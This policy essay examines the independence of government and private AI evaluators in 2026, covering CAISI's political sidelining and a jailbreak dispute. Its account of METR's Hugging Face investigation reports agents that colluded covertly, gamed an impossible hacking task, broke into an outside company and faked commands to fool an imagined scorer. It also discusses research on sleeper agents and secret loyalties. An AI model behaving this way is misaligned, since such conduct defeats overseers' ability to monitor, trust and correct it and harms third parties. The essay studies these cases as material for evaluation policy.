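Britain has shown that a government can recruit people able to test frontier models. It has done so for three years, at salaries well below those of AI companies, by offering interesting work and a public purpose, which non-profit evaluators also offer. But one success doesn't prove that most governments could do the same. The number of experts who will give up several million dollars for public service is limited, and the British institute has already recruited from other countries. It may be much easier for one government to find 100 such people than for five governments to find 300 each.

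Ball's warning about underfunding is much more convincing, at least for the United States. CAISI can lawfully pay as much as UK AISI does and has a far larger domestic pool of researchers to hire from. But its budget would cover only a few dozen testers, and it went through two directors within months. Congress could correct the underfunding in one budget, but anyone planning American policy has to allow for the possibility that it won't, or that a later Congress will reverse the correction.

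Public evaluators can test models about as fast as developers let them, so the argument about speed applies more narrowly, to how quickly they change their own procedures. They have been slower at this, as the July incident showed, and large organisations in general are slow at it. If AI companies soon use their models to build new ones much faster, an institute that reviews its safety rules once a year will be working with rules written for models several generations old.

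These difficulties don't clearly make it wiser to leave testing to private evaluators. Proposals for public oversight of those evaluators also require a well-funded body with skilled staff, and the legislature that gives CAISI $10 million would also set that body's budget. Brundage and colleagues' proposal comes closest to avoiding the problem because its oversight body could set its own staff's pay, but the body would still need an income that politicians could not easily cut.

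## Can a government evaluator be independent of politics?

Politicians can weaken a testing body by cutting its budget, replacing its director, stopping it from publishing or ignoring its findings. By most accounts, American officials did all of these things to CAISI in 2026, although some of their reasons deserve consideration.

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to run CAISI, but Burns lasted only four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising where Burns used to work. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a blander account from the Commerce Department, which said it had chosen Chris Fall while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.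 Fall ran the Department of Energy's Office of Science in President Trump's first term.

Both accounts could be true, because the department said whom it preferred but not why. The Post's explanation fits the circumstances. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

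The Commerce Department did not give conflict of interest as the reason for its decision about Burns, though there was a respectable argument for caution, since the head of a testing body shouldn't be tied to a company it tests. The British institute handled that problem by having its founder sell a stake in Anthropic.

### The June order and the halt to reports

On 2 June, Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave the main role in testing to agencies other than CAISI. Under the order, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal agency for defending civilian computer systems, must set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before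 they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval. It does not mention CAISI, though the agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary through the head of NIST.

The order's stated reason is that advanced AI raises national security questions that require agencies to act together. That is reasonable for hacking, because the NSA knows more about it than any civilian office, and a detailed public report on which model breaks into networks best would help criminals. But the classified process covers only hacking, so the argument doesn't extend to everything CAISI tests.

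The order also did not provide the new testers with money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for the technical work. CISA was poorly equipped to take on more work. The Brennan Center reports that the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

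The halt to CAISI's public reports became known a week after the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the halt. CAISI was to keep testing and share its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

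The halt was not complete. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published joint tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

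So CAISI could still publish on Chinese models. One innocent explanation is that a report on an open-weight model reveals few of the developer's secrets. A less innocent one is that the administration was happy to see Chinese models come off worse and didn't want the same scrutiny of American ones. The second explanation doesn't easily account for a complaint by Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. Trump's own AI Action Plan had asked for that research, and it was unlikely to embarrass the administration.

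Criticism also came from the president's party. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, on 26 June. Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and AI companies build better tests, and that CAISI had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models through its public reports on DeepSeek. A government could meet this request and protect its secrets by publishing a summary and classifying the rest.

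### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Axios' *"They screwed us"* (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June to say that Anthropic's most powerful models could be jailbroken. At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or the more capable Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

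Administration officials told Axios that Anthropic had known about the weakness and released the model anyway, and had not taken the June executive order seriously. They had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order against Anthropic in a letter, citing the fear that foreign intelligence services would use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

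Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes the danger. According to Anthropic, officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known, and Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same without a jailbreak. The US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic also told Axios the government had explicitly approved the release.

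Each side had reasons to present events in its favor, and the officials spoke anonymously. A government that suspects a serious hole in a powerful hacking model may reasonably act before it has proof. But the main disagreement was technical, over whether this jailbreak let people do anything with Fable that they couldn't already do with other models. CAISI exists to answer such questions. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its capabilities, yet the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

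Personal relations seem to have mattered more. One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the answer might be an "attitude fix". The company had also annoyed officials by enlisting a security expert they regarded as a "radical Democrat". Jassy took the warning to Bessent even though, as Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) notes, Bessent had no direct responsibility for AI testing.

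The administration lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Lutnick said the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, but it remained unclear which technical changes, if any, had satisfied the department, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Also in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

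Ball argued in 2025 that most worries about political pressure did not apply to a testing body without regulatory powers. That holds up in one respect, since these reports contain no allegation that anyone changed a CAISI result. But because CAISI lacked those powers, officials were free to make the largest American intervention in an AI release so far without relying on its work.

### A secret framework and a new chain of command

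Fall resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary, but in April the department had introduced Fall as "the next Director" without suggesting this. The department expected to announce a successor within weeks, but in November CAISI still had only an acting director.

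On 4 August, White House staff briefed AI companies on the finished testing framework that the June executive order had called for. They did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order doesn't explain this secrecy, since it classifies the hacking benchmarks but has no similar provision for the framework.

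Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the framework's contents, which had leaked. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but not to open models. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that people in the industry still didn't know in September who would review their models. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), critics said the government might be quietly deciding which companies got a head start.

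Although secrecy about test questions protects the test, officials mostly protect themselves when they also keep secret who runs it, which models it covers and what happens after a bad result, because outsiders can't tell whether the officials treated two companies alike. This matters a great deal when one of the companies is fighting the Pentagon in court.

In October the White House moved to take closer control of CAISI. Three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the office. When ABC News reported in November on CAISI staff's informal line to the White House, critics feared that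 officials would soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the office prominence and perhaps money.

The hopeful view has some support. CAISI's results counted for little in June partly because its staff were far from the decision, and UK AISI gets some of its influence from being close to the prime minister. But a testing body that depends on its patrons can lose them. Cairncross was out of office by late November, about six weeks after the reports of the new arrangement. Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job, according to a person familiar with the change cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, took over temporarily, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting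 National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*.

### Would the executive look for loyalty to itself?

The pressures described so far act on a tester that is trying to do its job. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, argue that there is one danger the executive branch does not want to test for at all. The danger, which they call a secret loyalty, is that a developer can train a model to secretly serve someone's interests whenever the chance arises. A model secretly loyal to a president might overlook evidence against that president's allies when sorting intelligence, or tilt thousands of policy memos slightly in one direction.

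Research gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. Dillingham and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained "sleeper agent" models that wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove this behaviour failed. In another experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, but the team that could only question the model did not.

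The executive branch has strong reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to China or to its own developer, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the executive itself. The executive also has the means to obtain such loyalty. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI developers. The Commerce Department grants export licences for chips, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. A company that expected faster approval or a better contract in return might bias its model in the government's favour without being asked.

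Dillingham and colleagues don't attribute this problem to one party. Their example of executive pressure is the Biden administration's effort to get social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court called that effort unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

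They offer no case of a government planting a loyalty in a model, so their argument is about incentives. The events of June support one premise, that AI companies yield quickly to pressure from the executive. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which sets out CAISI's duties under its new name, supports another, because it lists looking for backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems as a duty but includes no equivalent for American systems.

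The executive is less united than this argument implies. In 2026 the Treasury Secretary and the National Cyber Director could barely agree on who was in charge of AI. Engineers at the company, and probably several officials, would have to keep quiet about a secret loyalty, and a new president from the other party would have a strong motive to look for anything the previous one had left behind. Such a search would offer some protection, but only after a change of president, which the loyalty could prevent by helping the incumbent stay in office.

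### A tester under Congress

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create its own technical team, either inside an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The team would have the legal right to test the models that government uses, including the commercial ones on most officials' computers. It would try to provoke disloyal behaviour in these models and report the results to Congress and, where possible, to the public.

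The testers would then be people the president can't dismiss. Companies might also agree to the testing, because a developer under pressure to plant a loyalty in its model could answer that the testers would find it.

The first weakness of a congressional evaluator is that Congress could defund it for annoying the majority, as it defunded the Office of Technology Assessment. When the president's party controls both houses, Congress may be no more eager than the White House for testers to find that a model is loyal to the president. A law forcing companies to open their models to the testers would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

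A congressional body would also have little power to act on its findings. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give executive powers to an official whom it can remove, so the testers could publish a warning but not order a department to stop using a model. A warning might be enough for ordinary office software, but it would be less useful for a version that a company had adapted for classified military work, which the testers might never see.

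Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to audit the models on sale to the public, since many officials use the same ones. A more basic problem with this interim plan is that those researchers can mostly just question the models. Dillingham and colleagues themselves report that the only auditors who missed a model's hidden goal were those limited to questioning it. Such audits might catch a crude political bias, but they would do little to deter a careful developer, and a clean result could give false comfort. The main benefit would be to get companies used to outside testing, so that shutting the testers out later would attract notice.

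### What the law can protect

Other public bodies that deliver unwelcome findings have legal protections that CAISI lacks, the most familiar being fixed terms. Members of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but regulates nobody, serve for five years, and the law lets a president dismiss them only for causes such as neglect of duty. A rule like that would have made it harder, though not impossible, to drop Burns after four days. In 2025 Trump dismissed a member of the safety board and, after a poor jobs report, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who also had a fixed term. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of the federal consumer finance agency from dismissal, though protection for a body that only tests and reports might be easier to defend in court.

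A duty to publish may help more. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which checks the government's economic plans, to produce at least two forecasts a year, and ministers can't cancel one because they dislike the numbers. Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days, and to tell a congressional committee what it had left out and why. Officials could still keep an attack method secret, but they could not have stopped the reports in June with a quiet instruction. They might still pressure CAISI to test something else, so the law would also have to specify which models it must test.

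Separate funding protects against a slower kind of pressure. According to Transformer, about a third of CAISI's roughly $15 million for 2026 comes from a loan, which explains why estimates of its budget differ. A fee on developers could replace that money, but CAISI would then depend on the companies it tests unless Congress fixed the fee by law. Independent funding also fails to protect an agency if its head won't collect the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget, but in early 2025 its acting head declined to ask for the next instalment.

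The Commerce Department already has an inspector general, who investigates it from within and reports to both its head and Congress. The inspector general could find out who ordered the June halt, who had details of CAISI's new testing agreements taken off the department's website in May without explanation, and why in each case. Khanna had to put such questions in a letter. But Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, and a judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

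Junior staff also need protection, because a new director can't hide a finding if the testers are free to take it to Congress. American policy moved in the opposite direction in June 2026. AIP's *The Week of June 8, 2026* (2026) reports that Trump signed an order making about 8,000 federal workers much easier to dismiss, which the administration called necessary for accountability.

### A flaw of government, or of one office?

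Much of what happened to CAISI was easy because no law prevented it. Its duties, its reporting line and its right to publish all depended on the administration's goodwill. Transformer argues that writing CAISI into law would help shield it from political influence and stop a hostile administration from abolishing it. The United States has plenty of experience with such laws, so the events of 2026 don't show that an honest testing body is impossible under any American government.

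The legal explanation doesn't fit UK AISI well, however. It is only a unit inside a ministry, yet it published its frank report on the July incident in the same summer that CAISI's reports on American models stopped. British ministers seem to have chosen not to interfere. A later government might, particularly if the institute criticised a company that had promised to build data centres in Britain.

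Legal protection therefore makes interference harder but doesn't rule it out. A president who breaks a statute has to do it in public and may lose in court, while a phone call from the White House could be enough to sideline an unprotected office. That difference is probably enough to make a public evaluator worth trusting on ordinary tests of hacking or biological skill. It helps less with tests for secret loyalties, because even a well-protected CAISI would still belong to the executive branch, which has the most to gain if a secret loyalty isn't found.

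### Evaluators who can check the state

Most proposals for public oversight assume the danger is that a private evaluator will go easy on a developer. After 2026, it is easy to see how a government might misuse the powers these proposals would give a public body. It could withdraw the licence of an evaluator who contradicted the official reason for banning a model, or assign friendly evaluators to a company it favours.

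Private evaluators can make this harder if they are free to test the government's claims as well as the developers'. In June, two or three of them could have tried the Amazon jailbreak on Fable 5 and on rival models and published how much it added, without revealing the method. The public would then have had better evidence than the claims of anonymous officials and a company defending its product. If the jailbreak had proved serious, the results would have strengthened the government's case.

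Foreign institutes can do some of this too. When UK AISI and CAISI test a model together, as they did with Kimi K3, American officials can't easily suppress the result because the British also have it. But allies have their own reasons for tact, and the two institutes might agree to withhold their findings about an American model.

For the check to work, the law would have to protect private evaluators from the state. A court should be able to review any decision to withdraw a licence. An evaluator should be free to publish its conclusions unless officials can show that a particular detail is dangerous. It should also be free to reveal that officials asked it to withhold something. Brundage and colleagues' idea of letting several governments appoint the oversight body's board would also help, since no single president could then replace all its members.

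Private evaluators would still be unable to see most classified tests. If an evaluator got a clearance to see them, the government could end its involvement by revoking the clearance. Evaluators whose income comes from government contracts would have little more freedom than officials, so at least some of them need other funding. The obvious alternative is the AI companies, which also control access to the models.

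## Can private evaluators be independent of the companies they test?

A developer can influence a private evaluator without asking it to change a result. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it can see and for how long, and has a say in what it publishes. The developer may also pay the evaluator and hire away its staff. An evaluator that refuses the developer's money can still be influenced in the other ways.

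### How a company can influence its evaluator

Choosing the evaluator may be a developer's most powerful way to influence the results, because it leaves so little trace. If five organisations differ in strictness and a developer keeps inviting the two mildest, the public will get a more favourable picture than all five would have given, even if every report is honest. Experts quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* worry that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers.

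Payment influences evaluators because they hope for another contract, as Enron's auditors did. Access can influence an evaluator that takes no fee in the same way. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier research which found that researchers who depend on a technology company's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

A short deadline pushes an evaluator towards quick automated tests and away from slower work that might turn up something unexpected. After the tests, the company may control what the public learns. Reuters saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company has reason to protect its trade secrets, but readers may need some of them, such as how it trained a model, to judge the risk.

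Companies also hire evaluators' staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two safety researchers at OpenAI until October 2026, had come from UK AISI and Apollo Research. Testers who hope for such a job have a reason to avoid antagonizing the company, whether they work for a public or a private evaluator. People also move from companies to evaluators, as METR's founder, Beth Barnes, did after working at OpenAI, and such experience helps an evaluator know where to look.

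Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment as of December 2025 and found that companies had many opportunities to influence their evaluators. Companies took part voluntarily, and most of the work involved only a few of them. Evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and regulators rarely saw the contracts. Some system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, so readers couldn't ask them about the findings. Companies also frequently updated their systems without inviting the evaluators back.

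The survey doesn't show how often companies use this influence. With so little published about methods and contracts, an outsider usually can't tell whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

### What evaluators have negotiated

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that on 5 October both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control over evaluators who would work inside their offices. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators.

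Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since a team that has seen how two leading developers train their models has very valuable information. But an evaluator confined to one company can't compare it with others, and becomes more dependent on that company. Because there are so few qualified teams, some developers might also be left without an evaluator.

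On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access much like an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may dispute in public. METR is in the top tier. The table compares METR's terms with those of two other evaluators at Anthropic and with its own at OpenAI two months earlier.

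| Evaluator | What it could see | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | Records that OpenAI supplied, over six days on its premises | Its findings, after OpenAI had redacted non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Internal systems, for six staff with company hardware and desks, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly |
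| SecureBio at Anthropic, October | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Faculty at Anthropic, September | Not yet settled | Not yet settled |

Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and establish a working relationship. Some caution makes sense with an organisation that has never handled an AI company's secrets. But it means an evaluator must satisfy the company it is judging before it can publish freely. The pressure to soften its findings is therefore greatest when it is new, which is also when outsiders have the least reason to trust its work.

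The three kinds of evaluator also have different sources of funding. METR's policy is to take no payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research was initially funded by philanthropic grants. Apollo depends on developers in another way, because the main public record of its work on GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's own system card, although the card does include Apollo's caveats.

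Faculty is a commercial firm owned by the consultancy Accenture. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership to sell Claude to large businesses and train about 30,000 Accenture staff. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore hurt Accenture's sales, whatever Anthropic pays for the evaluation. Anthropic has said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess, but a business partnership can create just as strong a conflict of interest.

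### Six days at OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI after an attack in July 2026 is the best-documented case of a private evaluator working inside a developer. OpenAI was running its models on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises it later used to test Astra, when hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR soon called for independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents of this kind, or at least to review the companies' findings. On 29 July METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to do so.

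METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists seven questions that the investigators agreed to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the exercise itself had contributed. The agreement left out several questions that METR had wanted such investigations to cover, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, so METR could describe what the agents did but not judge how careful OpenAI had been.

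Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at the non-profit Redwood Research, did the work. They were supposed to have two days. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. Each transcript was the full record of what one agent did and wrote while reasoning. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits. On the last visit, it gave them a set of 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. These came from a simple search for every agent that seemed to have used the same hidden message board.

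To check the new set, the team drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but many transcripts had gaps, so the team had only a little over 90% of that activity. The extra visits also corrected a misunderstanding about "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in the messages. The investigators had thought it was a stage of some project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to the others. If the investigation had ended on schedule, they might have published an account that left out one of the main organisers.

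METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given an impossible task, since 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any answers they got by cheating.

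Much of what followed was an attempt to fool this imaginary check. Some agents sacrificed their own chances to run experiments for the group. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to do one thing while doing another. The fakes that METR noticed were all small, obvious tests.

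Three people established all this in six working days, from transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments each. Their work is strong evidence of private evaluators' skill, but METR's list of limitations shows just as clearly how much the three needed OpenAI's cooperation.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had since shut down, even for its own researchers. METR couldn't question the model or replay its decisions under different conditions, as UK AISI later did with Mythos 5, and so had no way to test whether the model's stated reasons caused its behaviour.

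The investigators also had too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they handed most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's software without making clear that it was deceptive. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied in its analysis but could not rule it out. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free, and OpenAI raised its usual limits on speed tenfold so that the team could finish.

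METR agreed to let OpenAI redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. Its private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. The public report states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what is noted in the text.

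METR also admitted in a footnote that its staff knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. The admission is candid, but readers can't find out which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

OpenAI called METR's work an independent investigation. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that no other industry would call it independent, since METR's access to the next incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first set of records proved inadequate.

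The dispute is partly about what "independent" means. Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent if the evaluator can use its own judgement and report its findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the equipment. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep doing so over time. METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it couldn't repeat the crucial tests and had no assurance of being invited back.

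That result fits what Adan and colleagues found when they examined 12 African evaluation projects and the joint exercises of government institutes. Evaluators who designed a test without controlling the resources it used were at most partly independent. The researchers count free computing from a provider as only partial control, because the provider can withdraw it. METR had the same problem despite being much richer than most of the African projects, which suggests that money alone wouldn't solve it.

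### The dismissals at OpenAI

METR's investigators relied on OpenAI's staff as well as its records. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth, partly to understand how the company had put together the data. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

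OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reported in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI began looking for a leak after a news site published details on 1 September of a new technique in Astra that was said to reveal less of the model's thinking. OpenAI suspected the three of passing information about model designs to Greenblatt. Security staff found that some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. OpenAI said that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the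 firings.

The researchers deny leaking anything. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

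Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the Wall Street Journal, he says he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had first removed company secrets from it. Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denied giving confidential information to reporters.

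Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what information it thinks the three mishandled, and the three have an obvious interest in denying it. A company also needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, or it will never give evaluators access to them. Even so, the effect on evaluators depends less on who is right than on what other employees believe. If employees can't tell which conversation with METR was the offence, they are safest saying very little to the next evaluator. Korbak told the newspaper that former colleagues were already afraid to talk to outsiders.

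He and the others also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to drop METR, but it had not done so by late October. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three had urged OpenAI in a public letter to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and that the company said it agreed with their recommendations. OpenAI then disclosed that it had run a pilot inside the company with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

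### Distrust from the government's side

Some Trump officials suspect that evaluators' ties to effective altruism give them the opposite bias. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, has described outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

Open Philanthropy, long the largest funder associated with the effective altruism movement, gave early grants to both Apollo Research and Redwood Research. People who join an evaluator because they fear AI may look harder for evidence of danger than for evidence of safety. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early investor in Anthropic. An evaluator with these ties could in principle be too alarmed about AI in general and too lenient with Anthropic.

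The evaluators' published work doesn't suggest that they are determined to find the worst. METR reported that when agents reasoned about tampering with their transcripts, they were trying to trick the automated scorer and not humans, which is less alarming than the behavior alone suggested. Apollo declined to treat its results on Astra as evidence in either direction. Two examples can't rule out a bias, especially one that affects which dangers a team chooses to study.

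"Pseudoscience" is too strong a word for work that comes with its methods, its error checks and a long list of its own weaknesses. But Sacks's complaint has some basis, because other researchers can rarely repeat these assessments. The Hugging Face transcripts remain private, so a sceptic can't check how METR classified the messages. Brundage and colleagues found that companies and evaluators usually don't publish a substantive threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. Without one, readers can't easily tell what result would have proved the evaluator wrong.

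A second team with a different outlook could review the same records and publish its disagreements, though it would need the developer's permission. Such a review would answer the charge of ideology better than any statement about funding.

### What evaluators can fix on their own

Evaluators can refuse payment from developers without anyone's permission, and METR does. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but someone else has to pay the salaries, and donors have views and investments too. Evaluators also still need the developer's computing power. An evaluator with $400,000 to spare could have bought its own, but OpenAI probably wouldn't have let METR feed OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a rival company's model. Commercial firms such as Faculty can't work for free. Brundage and colleagues want the field to urgently find other ways to pay evaluators.

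Disclosure is easy and already works fairly well. Because METR published its terms, anyone could see that its report left out OpenAI's safeguards by agreement, not because METR had found them sound. Brundage and colleagues would make disclosure of financial relationships mandatory. An evaluator can adopt that rule now, although a company that insists on secrecy can refuse to sign a contract with it. Disclosure also only helps readers discount the findings in a report, and doesn't provide the ones that were left out.

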